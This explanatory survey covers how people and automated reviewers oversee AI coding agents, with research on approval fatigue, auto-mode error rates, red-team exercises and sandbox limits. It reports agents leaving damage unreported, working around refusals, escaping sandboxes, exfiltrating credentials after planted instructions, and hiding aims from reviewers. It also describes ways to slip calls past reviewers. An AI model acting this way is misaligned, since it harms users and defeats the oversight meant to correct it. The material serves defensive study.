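Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. The rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied what people do by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

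Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Several interviewees described approval fatigue. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, stopped reading the requests and only tested the result. The sample was partly self-selected, and people tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual habits are probably less careful.

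Many users also reduce the number of prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything, though the user may believe that a checkpoint is still in place.

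Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what happens when the checkpoint fails, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered coding agents damaging or leaking files, or flaws that could lead to this. Harm had occurred in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its labels.

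User review was one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (six reports had both problems). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. Codex once prompted a user to approve a dense one-line script that replaced a single word in a file outside the project, and included an option to stop asking about that editing command.

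The damage was often permanent. Where the outcome was known, 23% of cases ended in total loss, 17% ended in partial loss, and another 29% took substantial work to repair. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases where its reaction was known, so users could not rely on it to report the problem.

Public reports can't show how often approval works, because users who refuse a bad command have no reason to write about it. They do show that tiredness is only one problem. Anthropic's study suggests the same, since even testers who met the dangerous command early in a session approved it about 83% of the time. Fewer prompts might only make tired reviewers as careful as those testers. Better information in each prompt may matter at least as much, although no experiment has yet separated the two effects.

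### Passing the question back to the user

Two common ways to reduce the number of approval prompts are to let a model filter the actions and to let users write rules in advance. Yan tested both, with disappointing results.

In the first arrangement, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each of the 18 actions before the study began. It allowed eight and sent the participant the other ten, which were all seven cases of overreach and three routine actions. The 44 people in this group still approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action.

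That difference is small enough to be chance, but removing eight routine prompts didn't make people much more selective. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about long sessions. It does show that a filter can identify every bad action and still achieve little if the person making the final decision approves those actions.

In the second arrangement, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. This group blocked 39.6% of the overreach, which Yan's adjusted estimate puts at 20 percentage points worse than approving every action, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The group also did worse than the one with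 the model's filter, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under users' own rules, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "ask" rule was most harmful for private information. Both attempts to read it were overreach and no task needed it, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with any task. Ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask".

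Yan could not establish why people who had written rules approved more when asked. Perhaps they assumed that anything reaching them had already passed their own rules. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Participants risked no money or data of their own, and a session took about 11 minutes.

All three groups reported a high degree of control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

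### Why asking more can protect less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect of fatigue with a formula for how reliably a reviewer judges requests:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

Here *l* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. Up to *C*, reliability is 1, meaning the reviewer catches every dangerous request. Each request beyond *C* lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until it reaches the floor, *r_min*. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2, and tries values of 10, 25 and 50 for *C*.

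With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, and five of them, spread evenly through the day, are dangerous. If the harness asks for approval of all 100, the reviewer's average reliability is 55.6%, so the reviewer stops 2.8 of the five on average. If it asks only about the 40 actions that look riskiest, and these include four of the dangerous ones, average reliability rises to 94%. The reviewer then stops 3.8 dangerous actions on average, even though the fifth runs without review.

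Asking less often is an improvement only if something other than the reviewer can already sort actions by risk. If the harness picked 40 actions at random, they would include only two of the five dangerous ones on average, and the reviewer would stop 1.9. To do better than asking about everything, the harness has to show the reviewer roughly three of the five.

Turan ran the same model on 125 difficult coding-agent actions that he had chosen and labelled by hand. About two-thirds were dangerous. Claude Haiku, a language model, gave the unclear actions a risk score, and the simulated harness asked for approval of every action above a threshold.

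| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that ran at the best share | Dangerous actions that ran when the harness asked about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking for approval of every action let through more danger than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Even the best setting let through a lot of danger because the risk scores were poor on such hard cases.

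Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation, not a measurement of people. He or she assumes that a reviewer gets worse with every request beyond some limit, so it is unsurprising that too many requests do harm. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh and never recovers during a break. Results from Anthropic's testers support the assumed decline with load, but the testers started at 17% instead of 100%. Nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real reviewers, so the best share of actions to ask about is unknown.

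An attacker could exploit an overloaded reviewer by burying one harmful request under many harmless ones.

### What checkpoints cost

Yan's participants took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 approval prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day spends 26 minutes on them. This is a low estimate, because those participants had nothing else to do. A developer who has turned to other work must also notice the prompt, remember what the agent was doing and then pick up the other task again. One of Salerno's interviewees said that clicking something every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

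The agent also has to wait for approval. If it works for two minutes between prompts and its user takes three minutes to notice each one, it is idle 60% of the time. Overnight, it may stop at the first prompt and do nothing until morning. Nuro, which Anthropic cites as a customer, runs research agents through the night in auto mode and reviews their finished work the next day, which it could not do if someone had to approve each step.

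Human approval also limits how many agents one person can supervise in parallel. If each agent asks for approval once a minute and each answer takes eight seconds, seven agents take up 56 seconds of every minute. With an eighth, requests arrive faster than the person can answer them.

It is harder to say how much approval prompts reduce output. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but this is a correlation. Developers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive, or may work on projects that suit agents. Counting pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. The true effect of removing the prompts could be larger or smaller than 25%.

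The prompts also use up attention that people could spend checking the agent's work. In Salerno's survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Reading the reasoning is one of the few ways to notice that an agent has misunderstood its task before it asks to do anything dangerous.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A developer who approves an agent's work all day writes less code, loses track of how the project fits together and becomes a worse judge of the next request.

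Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim. They present this as a possibility, not an observed effect.

This is a position paper, and its evidence comes largely from older kinds of automation and from studies of people who write or code with AI. The loss of skill is also a weak argument for removing checkpoints, since someone who delegates a task and never looks at it gets even less practice. It is a stronger argument against relying for years on the same tired person as the final safeguard.

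### Where human review still works

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes once, before work begins, in ordinary language, and it concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Some of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, so the 39% figure does not measure how much danger users catch. But it shows that the same users who approve nearly all permission requests will reject a proposal when they can judge it.

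Approving an agent's plan does not fully protect the user, because the agent may read hostile text afterward and nothing in the plan itself stops the agent from departing from it.

Users can also review the result instead of the steps, as long as somebody can still undo the changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes, but it can edit files without asking for approval, see what each of its commands actually changed and reverse its own mistakes. At the end, the user gets one list of the added, modified, deleted and renamed files, and accepts or discards the changes.

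In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but they stayed set aside so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as agents without it, and with fewer interruptions.

Someone in a hurry can skip a long list of changes at the final review as easily as a prompt, as Salerno's interviewee with the three-hour deadline did. The review also comes too late for anything that has already left the machine. Nobody can make an agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS still requires approval before the agent reads sensitive files. Emails and payments also need approval in advance.

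That leaves actions that are both rare and impossible to undo, such as publishing a release, deleting production data or sending a large payment. Anthropic recommends auto mode but advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

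Making approval prompts rare is probably not enough, given how much Anthropic's fresh testers missed. Each prompt also has to state the consequence in terms the person can judge. For a payment, that means the amount and the recipient. For a deletion, Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can reverse it and how. A person can judge "delete 4,212 customer records, no backup" directly, but may first have to work out what the equivalent database command does.

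Organisations can also test whether their reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the requests, much as Anthropic's study did, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also recommend rotating reviewers and having them occasionally do the underlying work without AI. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to rate employees.

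Even a correct refusal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal by other means. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to try another way after a refusal, but they may mean to rule out the goal and not just the command, and most approval prompts offer no way to say so. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let a person either refuse one attempt to read a password file or forbid anything that would need the password.

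## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer answers in seconds and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study, it blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and the reviewer does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant or on files it isn't shown.

### A tool call's path through auto mode

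Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. In auto mode it suspends some allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, so that the most dangerous calls reach the reviewer. It then allows, without review, tools that change nothing, such as file searches, and edits to most files in the project folder. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits to files that configure the agent.

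The reviewer's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, among them destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. It also lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. The prompt instructs the reviewer to judge actions by their actual effects, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should assess the script.

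The review has two steps. First, a fast filter answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Most calls pass this filter. If it flags a call, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the second step can reuse most of the first step's computation.

Text planted in a tool result can succeed as an attack only if the probe that scans incoming results misses it, the agent follows it, and the reviewer accepts the resulting call.

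### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's harness removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved something earlier. It also removes all tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address, the reviewer never sees the file, but it does see the agent trying to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

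Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer could read the explanations and results, it did worse on a set of real cases of overreach. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

A drawback of this design is that the reviewer can't determine where a value came from. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Some later rules work around this. For example, Anthropic now has the reviewer block a forced deletion when the folder's name came only from an earlier command's output. The agent can try again with the full path written out, which shows the reviewer what the agent would delete, but not whether it picked the right folder.

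CLAUDE.md is an exception to the separation between the agent and the reviewer, because both read it. A team can write "never force push" there once and steer both models. But most models in the GitInject experiments obeyed a planted file of this kind. Anthropic ignores reviewer settings stored in the project folder so that a downloaded project can't supply its own exceptions, but a planted CLAUDE.md could still influence both models.

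### Error rates at each step

A reviewer can block a harmless call (a false block) or let a dangerous one through (a miss). Anthropic had published rates for both errors by early April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer.

| Test set | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff: false blocks | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach: misses | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
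| Synthetic data theft: misses | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step reviews only the calls that the filter flagged, so it can undo false blocks and add misses, but it can't catch harmful calls that the filter missed or add false blocks.

Out of 10,000 ordinary calls, the filter alone would block 850, and the two steps together block 40. Auto mode pauses after 20 blocks in total, so an agent doing nothing wrong would pause after about 235 calls on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both steps.

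Anthropic doesn't publish how many calls in normal use are dangerous, so the number of misses can only be illustrated with an assumed rate. If 10 calls in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter alone would miss fewer than one on average, and the two steps together would miss 1.7. The reasoning step would thus prevent about 810 false blocks but let through about one more dangerous call.

On the same assumption, the full system would make 40 false blocks and about eight correct ones, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much danger the reviewer stops. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with just 26 harmless calls would also include a block.

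The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed nine. A sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

Based on 10,000 calls, the reviewer's false-block rate is probably between 29 and 54 per 10,000. However, all of those calls came from Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they included calls that normally skip the reviewer. If they did, the rate among calls the reviewer normally checks is higher.

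### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. One user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The reviewer took the general request as permission for the force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

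By October 2026 Anthropic had specified more precisely what counts as consent. Some rules are absolute, such as the one against sending private data outside. A user can override the others only with a message that describes the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does.

The reviewer readily approves explicit requests. *Ajar* (2026), a September measurement of agent defences, found that auto mode blocked some test calls when the instruction for each was in the agent's system prompt, but allowed every test call when the same instruction was in the user's message.

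This is mostly intended, since the user is in charge, but it becomes a weakness when someone else can write into the user's message. In a setup like Cline's, where strangers' issue titles went straight into the prompt, the reviewer would probably mistake the attacker's request for the user's consent.

### What happens after a block

The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic's reviewer refused this and asked the user what to do next. In most sessions the agent now learns only that the reviewer blocked the call, not why. That gives a hijacked agent less to argue against, but it may also make it harder for an agent that hasn't been hijacked to find an acceptable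 alternative.

Repeated blocks bring back the user in an interactive session but no longer end a headless run, so a persistent agent gets more attempts there. If each version of a dangerous call had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept rewording it would succeed within three tries 43% of the time and within ten tries 84% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because a reviewer that has blocked a call once is likely to block a reworded version too. Removing the limit on attempts still makes headless runs less safe.

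A reviewer can also do damage by blocking the wrong action. Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few of Johann Rehberger's attacks, the reviewer stopped the agent from shutting down harmful code that was already running.

The customers Vorwerck interviewed still make some decisions themselves. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. The health technology company Garner Health uses auto mode widely, but one of its managers has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publication, so their accounts show how satisfied users work, not how often auto mode fails.

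### The Apollo exercise

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared a set of the attacks that got past the reviewer, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them. Apollo then tested it again, also using attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

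On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the changes work beyond the examples Anthropic was given. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were or whether false blocks increased, and it warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

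Most of the improvement came from giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. The first design excluded these facts because they usually arrive in tool results. Claude Code can look up some of them itself and pass them to the reviewer without including text written by strangers.

### Codex's Auto-review

When a call in OpenAI's Codex would cross the sandbox's limits, a second Codex agent reviews it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

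This reviewer can read tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It is therefore better able than Anthropic's reviewer to find out where a value came from, but it may also read text that an attacker has planted. In some cases, OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
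|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach the reviewer | All except read-only calls, most project edits and calls that the user's rules settle | Calls that would cross the sandbox's limits, and some calls to outside tools |
| Reviewer's model when tested | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by April 2026) | GPT-5.4 Thinking, low reasoning (April 2026) |
| False blocks | 0.4% | 0.9% of reviewed calls, 0.07% of all calls |
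| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in total bring back the user | Three in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end the turn |

The two sets of error rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. OpenAI counted an action as harmless if a user had approved it, and users approve nearly everything. Its reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not very serious.

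They also warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave the exact target or scope unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts, each asking the agent to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A fixed policy defines what the user was entitled to change, and the test environment also contains similar items nearby that the agent must leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the agent, attempted 253 changes.

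| Changes attempted | Dangerous ones let through | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits inflate the total. The benchmark kept its lists of jobs and of stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list instead. In most companies, deleting a line from a local file wouldn't delete somebody's data. It could where a team manages its servers through files in the project, but the 70.3% is the better measure of the reviewer itself.

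Ji and colleagues say their study is a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their results show that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of case. The reviewer often stopped commands that deleted many things at once, but rarely stopped one that deleted a colleague's branch by name. It couldn't see the list of branches, so it couldn't check whose branch it was. Anthropic has since told the reviewer to block the deletion of certain resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

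Auto mode made little difference. The agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with all checks off, a gap that chance could easily explain.

The reviewer also never sees the contents of a script that was already in the project when a command runs it. It can judge a script that the agent has just written, because the text passes through a tool call. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command but different code behind the command. In one dangerous task, the user asks for a routine database update, and the project's own tool also deletes three tables.

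With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent model with no approval step, though in a different harness. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the model Anthropic normally uses, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than the performance of Anthropic's usual reviewer.

Showing a reviewer more text didn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues' own reviewer read the whole conversation instead of only the command, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, down from 44.1%. But it also blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts, up from 52.0%, because it blocked more readily without being able to tell the two apart.

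The researchers then had the harness run each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and report the effects to the reviewer before anything became permanent. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. Replacing Claude Code's normal reviewer with this method cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Wu and colleagues designed both the method and the tasks. The hidden damage was always deleted or overwritten files, which a trial run easily reveals. The method can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent email, so the researchers cut off network access. A hostile program could also detect the trial run and do its damage later.

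### Do the agent and the reviewer share blind spots?

A model that guards another model may make the same mistakes. In auto mode, the reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so a user who chooses Sonnet 5 for the agent has the same model in both roles.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. None could reliably tell correct code from wrong code. The study concerns code quality, though, and a hidden flaw in a program may be harder to spot than a command that deletes a database.

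Anthropic replies that the agent and its reviewer see different inputs. The Claude Mythos 5 incident suggests that this difference matters even when the model is the same, since fresh copies that saw only single results were better at recognising a real system. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent and the reviewer came from different companies, but most of the harm still got through because the reviewer lacked the information it needed.

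The reviewer's inputs probably matter more than the choice of model. Giving the reviewer different inputs from the agent's is a good defence against planted text and against an agent that argues for its own actions. It helps much less when both models misread the user, because both are interpreting the same words. Anthropic found that most of its misses were of this kind.

### Single calls and whole chains

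Auto mode's reviewer decides on one call at a time, but it also reads earlier calls and treats several commands joined on one line as a single action, so it could detect some harmful chains. However, the harness leaves read-only lookups out of the reviewer's input. If an agent opens a private file with its file-reading tool and then emails the contents, the reviewer sees only the email and has to detect the problem from the text or the recipient.

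The reviewer checks a complete sequence of actions only when a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, finishes. It can then attach a warning to the results, but the actions have already happened. The reviewer also checks the assignment before the subagent starts, because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages inside the subagent, and every task would otherwise look as if the user had authorised it.

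OpenAI reports that its reviewer would have refused at least one action in 96.1% of runs in a test called MonitoringBench. A refusal anywhere in the run counts, so the figure doesn't show whether the reviewer would have stopped the harm in time or identified how the steps fitted together.

AmPermBench scored each action separately, and Wu and colleagues left for later work the problem of harm split across commands that each look innocent. The closest evidence comes from the STAC attacks, where telling the agent itself to consider the whole conversation helped only briefly. A separate reviewer would not have read the false results in the record, but the attacker in STAC is the user, and auto mode's reviewer treats the user's words as consent.

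## Limits that hold even when the agent is fooled

Training, human approval and automated review all make harmful actions less likely, but each lets some through. Some designers instead assume that an agent will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit in advance what it can do. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so no wording in an email or a web page can lift them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

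In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users never to let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each phase of a tool-chain theft needs one of the three, so removing any of them prevents the theft.

Removing an agent's ability to send data is hard. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, because the requested address can contain stolen data. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it. When researchers report such a leak, the vendor usually blocks that particular route, but no vendor can protect a user who combines tools from several makers. Willison also distrusts products that promise to filter out attacks, since catching 95% of them would not be good enough in web security.

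The trifecta describes theft only, and a hijacked agent can also delete a database or make a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by broadening the third ability. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
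- C: it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta advises against letting the agent run unattended. The agent should at least have a person's approval or another reliable check, though Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its security guidelines have included a similar rule since 2019, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that rule, code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Neither rule depends on finding every flaw.

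Meta counts the properties per session, and each new session starts with a fresh context. The fresh context helps only if no hostile content carries over. An agent that loads its own notes from yesterday's browsing has untrusted input, even if it reads nothing new today.

### An email assistant and a coding agent

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this, but the user gives up something each time.

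| Property removed | What the assistant may still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail from trusted senders only | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | Work in a test environment without real mail | Any use on the real inbox |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

For an assistant that runs overnight, sending only to trusted recipients is probably the most useful of these limits. Limiting who can send it messages is less reliable, because a friend can forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. The hostile emails in the benchmark by Wei and colleagues came from apparently trusted senders and often succeeded.

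A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually has all three properties. It reads documentation and third-party packages, can open its owner's keys and can run commands that use the network. Meta's hypothetical in-house coding agent has access to production systems, so it isn't allowed to read untrusted input. Software filters everything the agent reads by who wrote it, and people review text that the filter excluded by mistake. This could suit a company that writes most of its own code, but a project built on hundreds of outside packages would have to hide much of what the agent needs to read.

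A developer could instead remove the agent's private access by running it in a container that holds the project but no keys. Cline's issue agent had no release credentials either, but it shared a cache with a job that had them. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to count what an agent can reach indirectly as well as the access listed in its settings.

Meta also lets an agent change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal systems. Any planted text it read while browsing would still be in its context. Cutting off communication would prevent theft, but the text could still make the agent damage those systems unless it also lost write access.

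### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to that label, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can write and communicate freely only where nothing important to its user is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

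Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers must still work out in advance which systems matter. The reply also covers only harm to the agent's own user. During a hacking exercise that contained nothing private, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on strangers' systems.

An agent with properties B and C can do damage even without an attacker. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers. An agent that reads only trusted senders could still delete mail like Summer Yue's.

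### Sandboxes and network restrictions

Operating systems can enforce part of the rule. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but it shows that enforced limits can replace many approvals.

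An internal exercise in February 2026 shows the kind of attack such a limit can catch. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

The instructions came from the user, so training the model to distrust tool results gave no protection. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach. The default sandbox allows commands to read files, so it would have blocked only the request.

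Most useful agents need some network access, and limiting them to a list of permitted destinations does not prevent every leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send out private data in a plausible message.

Anthropic had a subtler version of this problem in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and had to let that machine reach Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were an approved destination.

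The company fixed this with a program inside the virtual machine that rejects any request without that session's token. The company now treats permission to reach a domain as permission to use every function available there. So an agent allowed to reach GitHub to download code may also be able to publish there.

Enforced limits can fail because the software behind them has flaws. Anthropic found that widely used isolation tools held up, while the filter it had written failed. Claude Code also used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hostile project could run a command before the user had agreed. Capable models may look for such gaps themselves. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and OpenAI's agents got online in July 2026 through the one shared service their sandboxes could reach.

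Isolation also causes practical problems. Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need other programs on the computer. Those servers now run without the virtual machine's protection. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to collect logs afterwards instead of watching live.

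### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An agent's credentials determine what it can do after it reaches a service. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights for one session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's account. Code that takes over the virtual machine can steal that token but not the user's credentials.

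OpenAI's Atlas browser takes this further with a "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without the user's accounts. Willison calls this very smart and lets his own coding agents browse this way. A hijacked agent in this mode can't read the user's mail or place an order from the user's account, but the agent also can't do these things when the user asks it to.

A short lifetime makes a stolen token useless to an intruder who waits, as Cline's intruder did. But a hijacked agent can act while the token is still valid, and only narrower rights restrain it. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without deletion. A mailbox key that did not allow deletion would have protected Yue's email.

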